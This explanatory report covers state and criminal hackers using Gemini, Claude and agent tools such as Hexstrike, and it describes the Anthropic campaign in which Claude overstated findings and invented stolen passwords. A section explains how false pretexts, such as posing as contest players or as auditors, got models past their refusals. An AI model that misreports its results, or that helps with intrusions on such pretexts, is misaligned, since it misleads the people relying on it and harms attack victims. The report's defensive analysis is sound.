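Hackers whom GTIG linked to China's APT41 repeatedly gave Gemini the README pages of open-source tools (the introductory text published with the software) and asked for explanations and examples of use. The requests suggest that the group was looking for existing tools to adopt, and that Gemini reduced the reading this required.

The same hackers used Gemini to translate code and troubleshoot problems. According to TechNadu, this included trying to debug exploit code. Debugging exploits is further from everyday programming, but professional security testers also write and repair them.

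GTIG had given more detail about APT41's programming in November. Throughout August 2025, the group asked for help with C++ and Go code for several tools, including a command-and-control framework that the hackers called OSSTUN. The group also asked about two publicly available libraries for obfuscation, which makes code harder for analysts and antivirus software to recognize without changing what it does. The hackers were evidently already writing their own attack software and wanted help with parts of it.

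### APT42's tools and the WinRAR flaw

APT42, the Iranian group that had Gemini invent personas for its phishing, also used it "as an engineering platform", in GTIG's words. The group asked the model to write and debug code, and researched ways to exploit software. GTIG says APT42 was developing new malware but does not name the malware or report its use in an attack.

According to TechNadu, the group wanted to write a Python program to collect data from Google Maps and a Rust system for managing SIM cards, and it researched exploits for CVE-2025-8088, a flaw in WinRAR, a program for opening compressed archives.

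The first two are ordinary software. Salespeople collect map listings to find customers, and companies with many phones have to track their SIM cards. APT42 might have wanted the cards to register accounts that require a phone number, but that is a guess.

The WinRAR flaw has a more obvious use. Hackread's *Hackers Still Using Patched WinRAR Flaw for Malware Drops, Warns Google* explains that an archive exploiting it can look like a normal document while secretly saving malware to the computer's Startup folder. Windows then runs the malware whenever the user logs in. This would suit a group that is already good at getting people to trust its messages. But the flaw had been public for months, so APT42 could have learned about it without Gemini. WinRAR's maker fixed it in July 2025, and both state hackers and criminals were exploiting it against people who had not updated.

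### Help after a break-in

GTIG's November 2025 report gives the best account of what hackers ask once they are inside a network. It describes a suspected Chinese group that used Gemini throughout an intrusion campaign. The group first used it to research targets and ways to deliver malware by phishing, and later asked for help with moving from one computer to another, controlling the machines it had breached and getting data out.

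Some of the questions concerned Windows. Others were about systems that the group did not know well:

| System | What it is | What the group wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon EC2 | Virtual computers that companies rent from Amazon | How to use temporary session tokens |
| Kubernetes | Software that manages applications in isolated units called containers, which it groups into pods | How to identify Kubernetes systems, and commands to list the containers and pods |
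| vSphere | Software for running many virtual computers on a company's own machines | GTIG gives no details |
| macOS | The operating system of Apple's computers | How to get permissions on the machine |

The group's access to session tokens is good evidence that it had broken into something. A session token is a temporary credential that lets whoever holds it act as the legitimate user until it expires. The hackers needed to find out what to do with the tokens, and GTIG presumed that they wanted to get deeper into the victim's systems or steal data. A quick answer matters more here than in most of the other cases, because the token may expire while a hacker spends two days reading Amazon's documentation.

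The Kubernetes commands are used for internal reconnaissance. An intruder who wants a company's customer records first has to find out which applications run where. A new engineer at the company would need the same commands for legitimate work.

GTIG does not name a victim or say whether Gemini's commands worked or whether the group got any data out. It classed the case as a productivity gain, not a novel capability. That is fair if "novel" means new to hacking, but the group could now try things it had not known how to do. Without a model, it would have had to study Kubernetes or find a colleague who knew it. This is the clearest case in GTIG's reports of how a model can widen the range of systems in which a group can work.

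By September 2026, a Chinese group that Google calls BASIN CASTLE was also asking models to write malware and fix commands it wanted to run after a break-in, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026).

### How false pretexts got past refusals

When Gemini refused a request, some hackers lied about why they were asking. In the cases GTIG described in November 2025, they posed as students, security researchers or players in a hacking competition. People in these roles have good reasons to ask how attacks work, and Gemini cannot check whether a user is one of them.

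GTIG describes only one case in which Gemini first refused and then helped. A China-linked group got past the refusal by claiming to be in a capture-the-flag contest. The hackers then began many of their questions about exploiting particular programs and email services with the same claim, and also used it to get help with phishing and web shells.

The first time, the user mentioned a contest only after Gemini had declined to answer. This was a weak hint that something was wrong, since a real contestant might also explain herself after a refusal. Once the hackers began with the excuse, that hint was gone.

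In May 2026 GTIG described a variation in which hackers give the model a false role. China's UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert on a certain kind of software, then asked about flaws in TP-Link routers and in programs that use a particular file-transfer protocol. APT31 had used a similar approach in late 2025. GTIG treats the false role as a way around the safety rules. The hackers may also have wanted better answers, since many ordinary users assign a model a role for that reason.

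GTIG does not say how often these pretexts worked, though the contest excuse worked better than the copied jailbreak prompts described in its January 2025 report. Google says it has since updated Gemini to resist such requests.

### TEMP.Zagros gives away its own server

The Iranian state-backed group TEMP.Zagros, often called MuddyWater, pretended to be a student working on a final university project or someone writing an article on cybersecurity. The group had previously relied on publicly available hacking tools, but by the time of GTIG's November 2025 report it was developing its own malware, including web shells and a command-and-control server written in Python. GTIG called the change "an evolution in the group's capability".

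The hackers asked Gemini for help with a script that waits for encrypted requests, decrypts them and carries out the commands they contain, such as transferring a file. They had written the domain name of their command-and-control server and the script's encryption key directly into the code, so Google obtained both when the hackers gave Gemini the script.

A domain name lets defenders block connections to the server and search their networks for machines that have already contacted it. Someone who had recorded the group's traffic might be able to use the key to read the commands. GTIG says the information helped it disrupt the wider campaign and gave it a direct view of the group's tools and servers. It does not say how it disrupted the campaign or whether it found any victims.

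The easiest way to get a model's help with repairing a script is to paste in the whole file, including any secrets it contains. A group that does this several days a week has many chances to reveal a secret by mistake.

GTIG wrote that dependence on language models had led to serious security failures "in some observed instances", but TEMP.Zagros is its only example. The February report also mentions action based on hackers' "operational security failures", in a sentence almost identical to the one about TEMP.Zagros in November. In the February report, the sentence follows the cases of APT31, UNC795, APT41 and APT42, but GTIG does not describe such a failure by any of them. It may have reused the wording without a new example, or it may have withheld the details.

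### How much the help was worth

GTIG claims that Gemini made these groups faster, and the November intrusion suggests that it also let hackers work with more kinds of systems. Both effects are plausible, but GTIG measured neither. Google can see what a group asks and how often, but not how long the group would have taken without Gemini.

The answers can also slow hackers down. A model may supply code that does not run or a command that does not exist, and GTIG does not say how often this happened to the hackers it watched. The AI-developed exploit that GTIG found in May 2026 contained a hallucinated severity score. That error was harmless, but a similar one in a command could delay an operation. GTIG's Hultquist told CyberScoop that many countries were still working out where AI brought them more benefit than friction.

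He also expected AI to help small criminal groups more, on average, than state hackers. The cases above fit that view. APT41 was already writing its own command-and-control software, and the suspected Chinese intruder knew how to get into a network. Gemini could help them get past an obstacle sooner, whereas a beginner might have given up without it. TEMP.Zagros was only starting to write its own malware, so it probably had the most to gain of the state groups, although GTIG does not say that it needed Gemini to do so.

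In May 2026, GTIG reported that China's APT27 had used Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing a fleet of devices. Most of the work on such a program is ordinary software engineering. This one was set to pass traffic through three devices in a row, and it supported routers and mobile Wi-Fi units. GTIG concluded that it was probably for a relay network that hides where an attack comes from.

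Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) provides evidence from outside Google. Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group that attacks governments and defense organizations, used generative AI to improve a public proof of concept, code that demonstrates a flaw, for a WordPress plug-in. The improved version could scan for vulnerable servers automatically and on a large scale. The group had also installed Trae, an AI coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance, on its command-and-control server. Trend Micro's researchers could examine the finished exploit, while GTIG reports only the requests in most of the Gemini cases.

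One of the few figures for speed concerns a criminal group called TeamPCP. GTIG's researchers wrote, in a passage that SecurityWeek quoted in September 2026, that the group used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. Without knowing how long the group would have taken on its own, we can't tell how much of that speed came from the chatbot.

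## APT31 and the move towards automated attacks

Most of the hackers described so far asked Gemini questions and acted on the answers themselves. The Chinese group APT31 tried to hand over more of the work. In late 2025 it used Gemini to analyze weaknesses in the systems of specific American targets and to plan tests of them, and it mentioned trying Hexstrike, a program that lets a language model operate hacking tools. GTIG had not yet seen AI agents used in real attacks. Nine months later it announced that hackers had automated every step from finding a flaw to breaking in.

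### Who APT31 is and why the United States sanctioned it

According to the US Treasury, APT31 works for the Hubei branch of China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency. The group consists of intelligence officers, contract hackers and support staff, and the branch set up a front company for it in Wuhan in 2010.

In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the company, Wuhan Xiaoruizhi Science and Technology, and two hackers connected with it, Zhao Guangzong and Ni Gaobin, over attacks on critical infrastructure. APT31 had broken into an energy company in Texas and a maker of flight simulators for the US military, among others. Zhao had also run a phishing operation against the US Naval Academy in 2020. The sanctions froze any US property held by the company or the two men and barred Americans from doing business with them. Britain sanctioned all three the same day.

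US prosecutors charged seven men at the same time, including Zhao and Ni. They alleged that the group had sent more than 10,000 emails that seemed to come from news organizations or journalists, each containing a hidden tracking link. If a recipient simply opened the email, the hackers learned that person's rough location, device and network, which helped them prepare a more direct attack. APT31 was collecting technical information about its targets on a large scale long before it used Gemini.

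### What APT31 asked Gemini to do

APT31 gave Gemini the role of a cybersecurity expert and also invented a role for itself. In a prompt that GTIG published, the user claims to be a security researcher who is "trialling out the hexstrike MCP tooling". Under this cover, the group had Gemini analyze vulnerabilities and write testing plans for particular targets. GTIG mentions three techniques, all useful against an organization's websites:

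- **Remote code execution** means running one's own commands on someone else's server over the internet. It is usually the most valuable thing an attacker can achieve against a server.
- **SQL injection** means typing database commands into a field meant for something else, such as a search box. If the programmer was careless, the website passes them on to the database, which may return its customer records.
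- **Bypassing a web application firewall** means getting past a filter that blocks suspicious requests, for instance by rewriting a request so that the filter no longer recognizes it.

GTIG says that Gemini analyzed "test results" against specific US-based targets, so the hackers had probably already probed real American systems. UNC2970, by contrast, could find out what a company's engineers earn without touching its computers. It is unclear from GTIG's wording whether the results concern all three techniques or only SQL injection, and GTIG does not say whether Hexstrike produced them.

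It is also unclear how far the trial of Hexstrike went. The hackers may have connected Gemini to the program, or run the program separately and pasted its output into Gemini. They may even have mentioned Hexstrike only to make their story more convincing, since the published prompt comes from what GTIG calls a fabricated scenario. GTIG, however, evidently believed the trial was real.

GTIG does not name the targets or report that APT31 broke into any of them. It describes the activity as reconnaissance and says Google disabled the assets involved. As with UNC2970, GTIG remarked that the requests blurred the line between routine professional work and preparation for an attack. The line is clearer in this case, though, because a legitimate tester has permission from the organization being tested, usually in writing. Gemini could not determine whether APT31 had that permission, but someone could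 check.

### How Hexstrike connects a model to security tools

Hexstrike is a free, open-source program released in 2025. Its developer intended it for penetration testing, in which an organization pays specialists to try to break into its systems. In September 2025 the security firm Check Point reported that hackers were already discussing how to use it to exploit newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment.

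A language model can only produce text. To scan a server, it needs other software that turns its text into action. Hexstrike does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. Developers use MCP to connect models to calendars, databases and company documents. Hexstrike uses it to connect them to more than 150 security tools. The arrangement works like this:

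1. Hexstrike gives the program in which the model is running (the client) a list of its tools, with a description of what each does and what information it needs.
2. The client shows this list to the model along with the user's goal.
3. The model answers with a request to use a particular tool on a particular target.
4. The client passes the request to Hexstrike, which runs the tool and sends back the output as text.
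5. The model reads the output and either requests another tool or reports to the user.

Testers have long written scripts that run one security tool after another. A script follows the sequence its author planned, so if a server returns an unexpected response, the script may stop or carry on pointlessly. A model can try something else when that happens, which is the main thing it adds, because the tools themselves are old and widely available.

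At step 4, many clients ask the user to approve each request before passing it on, but users can often switch this off. The same model and tools can therefore run under close supervision or with none, and someone who sees only the software cannot tell which.

The model also has to process the tools' output, so the provider of a commercial model such as Gemini can see which systems hackers are scanning and what they find. Hackers can avoid this by running a model on their own computers.

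### Three degrees of automation

People use "AI-powered attack" for anything from a translated email to a break-in that no human supervises. These attacks differ in who runs the tools and who decides what to do next.

| Degree | Who runs the tools | Who decides the next step | When a person is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person | A person, after reading the model's answer | Throughout |
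| Supervised tool use | The model, through connected software | Mostly the model | At important decisions, such as whether to break in |
| Unattended operation | The model, through connected software | The model | Before the start, to build the system and set its goal |

An operation can be automated to a different degree at each stage. A group might let a model scan for weak servers unattended but have an experienced hacker take over once the group is inside a network.

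State groups in GTIG's February report used Gemini almost entirely for advice. APT42 still had to send its own emails, and APT41 had to install the tools that Gemini explained to it. APT31's vulnerability analysis and testing plans were also advice as GTIG describes them, but if the group did connect Gemini to Hexstrike, it was experimenting with supervised tool use. UNC795's unproven code auditor is a weaker sign of interest in agents.

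None of the cases in the February report was an unattended operation. GTIG had found a tool called AutoGPT, which was advertised as able to create autonomous agents, but it had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild". Google had similarly said in 2025 that it had seen nothing like an "agentic attacker". Covering the February report, CyberScoop noted that no state group had used Gemini to automate large parts of an attack, and contrasted this with a Chinese campaign that Anthropic had found.

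### Anthropic's account of the Claude Code campaign

Anthropic described that campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The company had detected the activity in mid-September and attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a small number of these organizations.

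The method of the hackers who used Claude resembled APT31's. They told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were running defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They connected Claude through MCP to security tools, most of them ordinary. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by intelligence value.

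Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The hackers chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning to exploitation or to decide what data to take. They still supervised Claude, but used it on a far larger scale than any hackers described in GTIG's February report used their tools.

The percentage is less informative than it sounds. A model may check thousands of web pages, while a hacker needs only a minute to decide whether to use a stolen password. Humans therefore account for a tiny share of the actions, but a much larger share of the decisions that could expose the operation or determine what it achieved.

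Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Critics doubted Anthropic's account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that security firms usually share, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so other defenders could neither confirm the account nor search their own networks for the same hackers. It first stated that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then had to correct this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Anthropic of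 scaring people to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

The complaint about evidence still stands, since outsiders cannot check the figure of 80 to 90 percent. Tentler's more general doubt has not held up. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face without a hacker directing it. Otto mentions the incident in his article on GTIG's November findings.

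GTIG published its statement about agents three months after Anthropic's account, but the two are compatible. Google can see how people use Gemini but not how they use Claude. People also approved the main steps in the campaign against the 30 organizations, so it would not count as autonomous under a strict definition.

### APT45's thousands of prompts

By May 2026, GTIG had found state hackers automating their use of models in two ways. APT45, a North Korean group that many researchers call Andariel, used the simpler one. It sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze publicly known flaws one after another and check proof-of-concept exploits for them.

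The group sent thousands of nearly identical prompts, too many to type by hand, so it probably had a program that took the next flaw from a list, put it into a standard prompt and saved the answer. GTIG calls the analysis recursive, which suggests that some of the answers led to further prompts. In a setup like this, the list and the program mostly determine the next step, so the model's role is closer to giving advice in bulk than to acting as an agent.

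Using a model to sort through disclosed flaws and published exploits could still be valuable. Companies disclose far more flaws than a small team can study, and many published exploits do not work, so a model that can sort through them lets the team focus on the few that look promising. GTIG thought the result was an arsenal of exploits that would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance", but it does not say how many working exploits APT45 obtained or whether the group used any of them.

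GTIG also does not explain how the model checked the exploits. Reading the code can reveal an obvious mistake, but the only reliable test is to run the exploit against a vulnerable system. GTIG saw hackers try the agent programs OpenClaw and OneClaw together with deliberately vulnerable test systems, and took this as a sign that they wanted to make their exploits more reliable before using them. On such a system, an agent can run an exploit, see whether it worked and revise it without alerting any victim.

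Other hackers tried to improve the model's judgment instead of giving it more tools. They experimented with an add-on for Claude Code that contains knowledge from more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, which the Chinese platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. These examples may help a model notice the kinds of logical errors that an experienced tester would look for. The cases are old, but programmers still make many of the same mistakes.

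### The agents used against a Japanese technology firm

The second example in GTIG's May report was much closer to what APT31 had said it was trying. A suspected Chinese group used Hexstrike and a similar program, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a well-known cybersecurity platform in East Asia.

The group combined Hexstrike with Graphiti, which gives an agent a long-term memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and scanning a large company quickly produces more than that. Without long-term memory, the agent may lose track of what it has already found and scan the same systems again. Graphiti stores facts as a network of connections and records when each was true. It might record that a web address belongs to the company, that the address leads to a particular server, and that the server responded on Tuesday.

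The agent used this record to decide what to do next. GTIG says the agent switched by itself between subfinder, which looks for web addresses belonging to an organization, and httpx, which checks which of them respond. If subfinder finds a forgotten test site, for example, the agent can have httpx check whether it is still running, save the result and move on to the next address without waiting for a hacker to read it.

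Strix, which did a different part of the work, uses several agents to look for vulnerabilities and then verify them. Verification leaves a hacker much less to check, because automatic scanners report many problems that turn out to be harmless and a model may report some that don't exist, as Claude had done.

GTIG concluded that the model was no longer "a passive advisor" but an active participant in the attack. For the two Asian targets, that description fits the research stage. GTIG says the tools needed "minimal human oversight" to discover weaknesses, but it does not say that the group broke in, or who would have decided to exploit what the agents found. Another example of active participation in the report is PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini to operate a victim's phone.

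Within three months of its report on APT31's trial, GTIG had found a suspected Chinese group using Hexstrike on real targets. GTIG does not connect the two cases, and anyone can download Hexstrike for free, so this may well have been a different group.

### A credential theft built in under six hours

GTIG returned to the subject in its September 2026 report, describing a criminal case in which TeamPCP stole login details en masse in less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, the attacker had compromised an organization's cloud infrastructure and then used an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and agent instructions written in advance. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attackers also used agents for the initial cloud compromise, which would make the model's role larger.

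CyberInsider writes that hackers were now building systems that could scan targets, deal with failures and collect credentials on their own. Automating the response to failures saves the most human time. In a large campaign, some servers will time out, others will reject a request, and some will store passwords in an unexpected place. An agent can read the error message, rewrite the code and try again while the rest of the campaign continues. Otherwise, a programmer would have to find each problem and change the script.

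Criminals could already steal passwords in bulk easily by using infostealers, programs that copy the saved passwords from any computer they infect. An infostealer depends on someone running it by mistake, but TeamPCP's agents searched for credentials themselves. GTIG called this a transition to "offensive agentic harvesting", in a passage quoted by SecurityBrief.

Someone still wrote the instructions and started the campaign. In the same September report, GTIG said it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

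On 30 October, GTIG and Mandiant published advice on defending networks against "machine-speed intrusions" in Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). ARTEX is one of several agent programs for penetration testing that hackers had begun to use in break-ins.

### exploit_agent and the threshold GTIG announced in November

GTIG's report of 16 November describes exploit_agent, a system that its researchers found on a server the hackers had left exposed to the internet. It exploits the delay between the moment a software maker publishes a security update and the moment its customers install it. Riley and Otto describe how it works:

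1. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after each update.
2. A model works out from the changes which flaw the maker has fixed.
3. The system writes an exploit for that flaw.
4. It launches the exploit automatically.

An update that fixes a flaw also shows roughly where the flaw was. Someone searching for an unknown flaw may have to read a million lines of code that contain nothing useful, whereas an update may change only a few dozen. GTIG thinks that attackers may therefore find it more efficient to use models on flaws with a published fix than to hunt for zero-days. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that everyone can see an update as soon as it comes out, but it protects only those who have installed it.

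The server also held data from victims, so the hackers had got into real systems. They seem to have been most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not say how many organizations they breached.

GTIG did not name a group or a government. Its evidence about the hackers consists of Russian-language comments in the code, including an instruction to enter the system's access keys in the configuration file and "not in the chat". That sounds like a coding assistant instructing its user, so a model may have written part of exploit_agent too. The use of Russian does not show that the hackers work for the Russian state, and their choice of targets does not obviously suggest espionage.

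### How much of the attack ran without people

Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote GTIG's report, told Information Age that the operation was the first example GTIG had found of hackers using models to automate discovering a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get into organizations. Otto makes a broader claim, that AI ran the attack from start to finish with no human involved.

The steps after a break-in are less clear. The server held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing web shells, and one for deleting rival hackers' web shells. Scripts can do all of this without a model, and a person may have decided when to run them. The published accounts do not establish who or what chose the data to steal.

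The Hill's *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (2026) reports that GTIG placed the overall threat at "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This is difficult to reconcile with an attack that involves no people. Most likely, exploit_agent ran unattended from the update to the break-in, while a person built the system, supplied its keys and kept the server running.

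Even so, it was a real change from February. In Anthropic's case, a hacker had to approve the move from scanning to exploitation, whereas exploit_agent made that move without human approval. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) takes its title from this finding, but Hultquist was more measured, saying that attackers were mostly going after known, unfixed problems, only much faster and on a larger scale.

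Most of the other cases in the November report involved less automation. One hacker used CAIRN, a system of several cooperating agents, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another adapted a program called PentAGI and used it to scan a wide range of organizations in Asia between late August and early October. Riley writes that hackers use such programs to automate individual steps of an attack, which puts these cases closer to supervised tool use.

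### Speed, failed exploits and noise

The best evidence of speed comes from two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. Hackers exploited them in late August 2026, before a fix existed. After the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Riley reports that four days after the disclosure, the security firm GreyNoise saw a campaign hit hundreds of organizations, and that the attackers had probably used models to build their exploits. In one case, they gained control of an administrator account for the victim's whole network within minutes.

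A company that tests each update for two weeks before installing it has no good answer to attackers who need four days.

Models also produce many exploits that fail. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. This is a nuisance for a hacker who has to test each one by hand, but it matters less to a system like exploit_agent, which can try an exploit and move on to the next with little effort if it fails.

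GTIG also counted 22 zero-days that hackers exploited in August 2026. The monthly figure was 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025. AI may well have contributed to the rise, since GTIG reported in May on a zero-day exploit apparently built with AI. But the count covers all exploited zero-days, however hackers found them, so it doesn't show how much of the increase is due to AI. It also doesn't measure what systems like exploit_agent do, because they start from flaws that have already been fixed.

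For now, unattended systems are easier to detect because they try many things in quick succession and leave many traces. This is a more serious weakness for a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for two years than for a thief who copies a database in ten minutes and may not care if the victim notices an hour later. This may be why GTIG's first example of an unattended break-in did not come from a known state group, although states have more money and skilled people. Costello also thought that state hackers kept their edge in long, targeted operations.

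However, Otto reports that GTIG found a China-linked state group building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

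## Russia's part and the use of Gemini for propaganda

The opening summary of GTIG's February report lists North Korea, Iran, China and Russia as countries whose hackers used AI in late 2025. The report then describes individual North Korean, Iranian and Chinese groups, but no Russian group. Russia appears again only in the short section on information operations, alongside China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. GTIG also mentions Russian-language criminal forums, but people of many nationalities use those.

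GTIG did not attribute UNC6418 to any country. The group's phishing targeted Ukraine and the defense sector, which makes Russia an obvious suspect, but the choice of victims alone does not identify an attacker.

GTIG may have listed Russia in the summary because of its propagandists, but that passage is about government-backed hackers, and it omits Saudi Arabia, which also appears in the propaganda section. Either GTIG saw Russian hackers using AI and chose not to describe them, or it worded the summary loosely.

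GTIG's earlier reports had little on Russian hackers' use of Gemini. In January 2025, GTIG judged that the three Russian hacking groups it had found made limited and mostly benign use of Gemini. One group asked Gemini to rewrite publicly available malware in another programming language, add encryption to some code and explain how a piece of malware worked. GTIG's November 2025 report did not include Russia in its list of states misusing Gemini throughout their operations. The Russian case in that report was APT28's PROMPTSTEAL, which queried the Chinese model Qwen.

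### The group behind CANFAIL

GTIG knew of a suspected Russian group that used language models. According to Phillips (2026), in *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies*, GTIG had described the group in its report on the defense industry, published on 10 February, two days before the Gemini report.

The Hacker News (2026) gives the details. The group may be affiliated with Russian intelligence, and it attacks Ukrainian defense, military, government and energy organizations. GTIG considered it less skilled and less well funded than other Russian groups, but said it had begun to overcome "some technical limitations" with language models. It used them to research targets, write phishing messages and answer basic questions about what to do after a break-in and how to set up command-and-control servers. A typical attack went like this:

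1. The hackers compile a list of email addresses for a particular region and industry.
2. They write to these people in the name of a Ukrainian energy company, apparently with text from a language model.
3. The email links to a compressed archive on Google Drive. The file inside has a name ending in ".pdf.js", so it looks like a document but is a JavaScript program.
4. When the victim opens the file, the program, CANFAIL, shows a fake error message. Meanwhile, it downloads more malware, which runs only in the computer's memory.

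GTIG did not name the model in the passages that The Hacker News quotes, but it was probably Gemini. GTIG could hardly have known what the hackers were asking without seeing their prompts, and it can most easily see prompts sent to Gemini.

Evidence from another company supports this. In May 2026 the Finnish security firm WithSecure described a group it calls GREYVIBE, which has attacked Ukrainian targets since at least August 2025. In the firm's full report, *GREYVIBE*, Hassan Nejad (2026) notes "significant overlaps" with the CANFAIL attacks. In December 2025, for example, GREYVIBE also posed as a Ukrainian energy company and sent links to Google Drive archives containing a JavaScript file that displayed a fake error. Google and WithSecure also link their groups to the same October 2025 campaign, in which victims saw fake security checks with instructions to run a command on their own computers.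 The two companies are probably describing the same hackers.

WithSecure found strong indicators that GREYVIBE used Gemini, ChatGPT and the image generator Ideogram. This is the best public evidence that hackers working in Russia's interest were using Gemini around the time of GTIG's February report.

Whether GREYVIBE works for the Russian state is less clear. Its members speak Russian, keep Moscow working hours and gather the kind of information that Russian intelligence would want. But they also installed a cryptocurrency miner on a few victims' machines, and a version of one of their programs turned up in apparently unrelated criminal attacks. WithSecure thinks current or former criminals may belong to the group, but cannot say whether they have joined a state-backed team or only take tasks from one.

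Besides email, GREYVIBE used AI to generate images for fake Ukrainian adult-club websites that infected visitors' phones and computers. The confirmed victims included Ukrainian combatants, many in Kharkiv, whom the hackers had approached on Telegram while posing as women. WithSecure also believes that an AI model helped write LegionRelay, the group's program for controlling infected Windows computers. Design flaws in LegionRelay exposed part of the hackers' control system, which let WithSecure observe the group for an extended period. AI helped both GREYVIBE and TEMP.Zagros, the Iranian group that gave Gemini its server's address, build tools beyond their usual ability, but both groups were still careless.

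### Decoy code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM

In May 2026, GTIG reported that a language model had also written part of CANFAIL itself. The program contains large blocks of code that do nothing and are labeled as unused in the comments. A person hiding malware would have little reason to label the filler, but language models routinely explain the code they write, so GTIG concluded that the hackers had probably asked one for a large amount of inactive code.

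LONGSTREAM, a program that downloads other malware, contains similar padding. Much of its code deals with routine administrative tasks unrelated to its purpose. It checks 32 times whether the computer's clock is on daylight saving time. GTIG found both programs in attacks on Ukrainian organizations by hackers with suspected links to Russia.

The padding makes the harmful lines a smaller part of the file and surrounds them with activity that looks innocent. Malware authors added junk code long before they had language models, but a model can write filler that resembles real software and vary it for each attack, which makes it harder for antivirus programs to recognize the file by its text. But defenders can also search for patterns in the padding, such as comments marking code as unused and the same clock query repeated 32 times. GTIG does not say how often the padding got past security software,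 or which model wrote it.

### Why Google saw so little Russian use

GTIG wrote in January 2025 that the reasons for the low use were unclear, and suggested the first three explanations in the table below. The fourth draws on a report by Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, which The Record's *Ukraine says Russia is deploying AI-powered malware on the battlefield* summarized in May 2026. According to the council, Russian hackers increasingly use ChatGPT and Gemini to research targets, develop exploits and write malware.

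| Possible explanation | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Russian hackers avoid Western services so that nobody can monitor them | None beyond the low use itself | Conjecture, and GREYVIBE does not fit it |
| They use Russian models or run models on their own machines | The Record reports that hackers run open models such as Llama privately | Plausible, but nobody has shown how common it is among Russian groups |
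| They prefer other companies' models | APT28 used Qwen, and GREYVIBE apparently used ChatGPT as well as Gemini | Supported for these two groups |
| They use Gemini through accounts that Google cannot link to them | The Record reports that hackers use disposable or compromised accounts | Conjecture as far as Russian use of Gemini is concerned |
| GTIG saw more than it published | Russia is in the summary but has no case study | Conjecture |

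The third and fourth explanations seem the most likely, and both can be true. APT28's malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face, an American company, probably with stolen access tokens, so the group seems to have cared more about hiding its identity than about where the servers were.

GTIG's January 2025 count would also have missed some users, because it covered only groups it already knew. The CANFAIL group was undocumented until GTIG described it in February 2026.

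Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in emphasizing the threat, and its report partly repeats earlier findings by security researchers. But its findings on the use of ChatGPT and Gemini match WithSecure's.

### What propagandists wanted from Gemini

In January 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) identified four Russia-linked groups using Gemini for information operations. Half of their activity came from KRYMSKYBRIDGE, which GTIG connects to a consulting firm that works with the Russian government. About 40 percent came from people associated with organizations once controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group.

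Propagandists may have less to hide from Google than hackers do, because they intend to publish what they ask Gemini for, such as a catchier headline. A hacker who asks about a victim's network reveals the operation.

Most of these groups' requests resembled ordinary marketing work. Russian propagandists used Gemini to rewrite article titles to attract more attention and to plan social media campaigns for different platforms and regions. Iranian propagandists asked for hashtags in English and Farsi, text that would rank well in search engines, and a report critical of Bahrain. DRAGONBRIDGE, the most prolific pro-China group that GTIG tracks, mainly did research, focusing on the United States and Taiwan.

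A year later, the requests had changed little. GTIG wrote in February 2026 that propagandists were still using Gemini for research, writing, translation and adapting texts to local audiences. They also asked it for articles, "assets" (which would cover images and other campaign material) and help with code. GTIG said actors from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and propaganda for digital platforms and for physical media such as printed posters.

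GTIG added that it had not found the generated content "in the wild", meaning in circulation. Since it also said that the same actors were producing propaganda, it presumably saw them prepare the material in Gemini but could not match it to anything published. Such matching is difficult because an editor may rewrite or translate an article before publication, and a poster on a wall in Riyadh or Tehran leaves no trace online unless someone photographs it. GTIG's failure to find the content is therefore only weak evidence that nobody used it.

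GTIG also saw no successful automation of propaganda campaigns. In an automated campaign, a program might pick news stories, send each to a model to rewrite with a certain slant and publish the results on dozens of websites without an editor. Some propagandists had come close to this with other tools. In 2024 the pro-Russia group known as CopyCop ran fake American and European news sites, and some of its stories still contained data showing that someone had told a language model to rewrite genuine articles from a particular political perspective. GTIG's finding covers only the campaigns it observed, so it doesn't rule out automated propaganda elsewhere.

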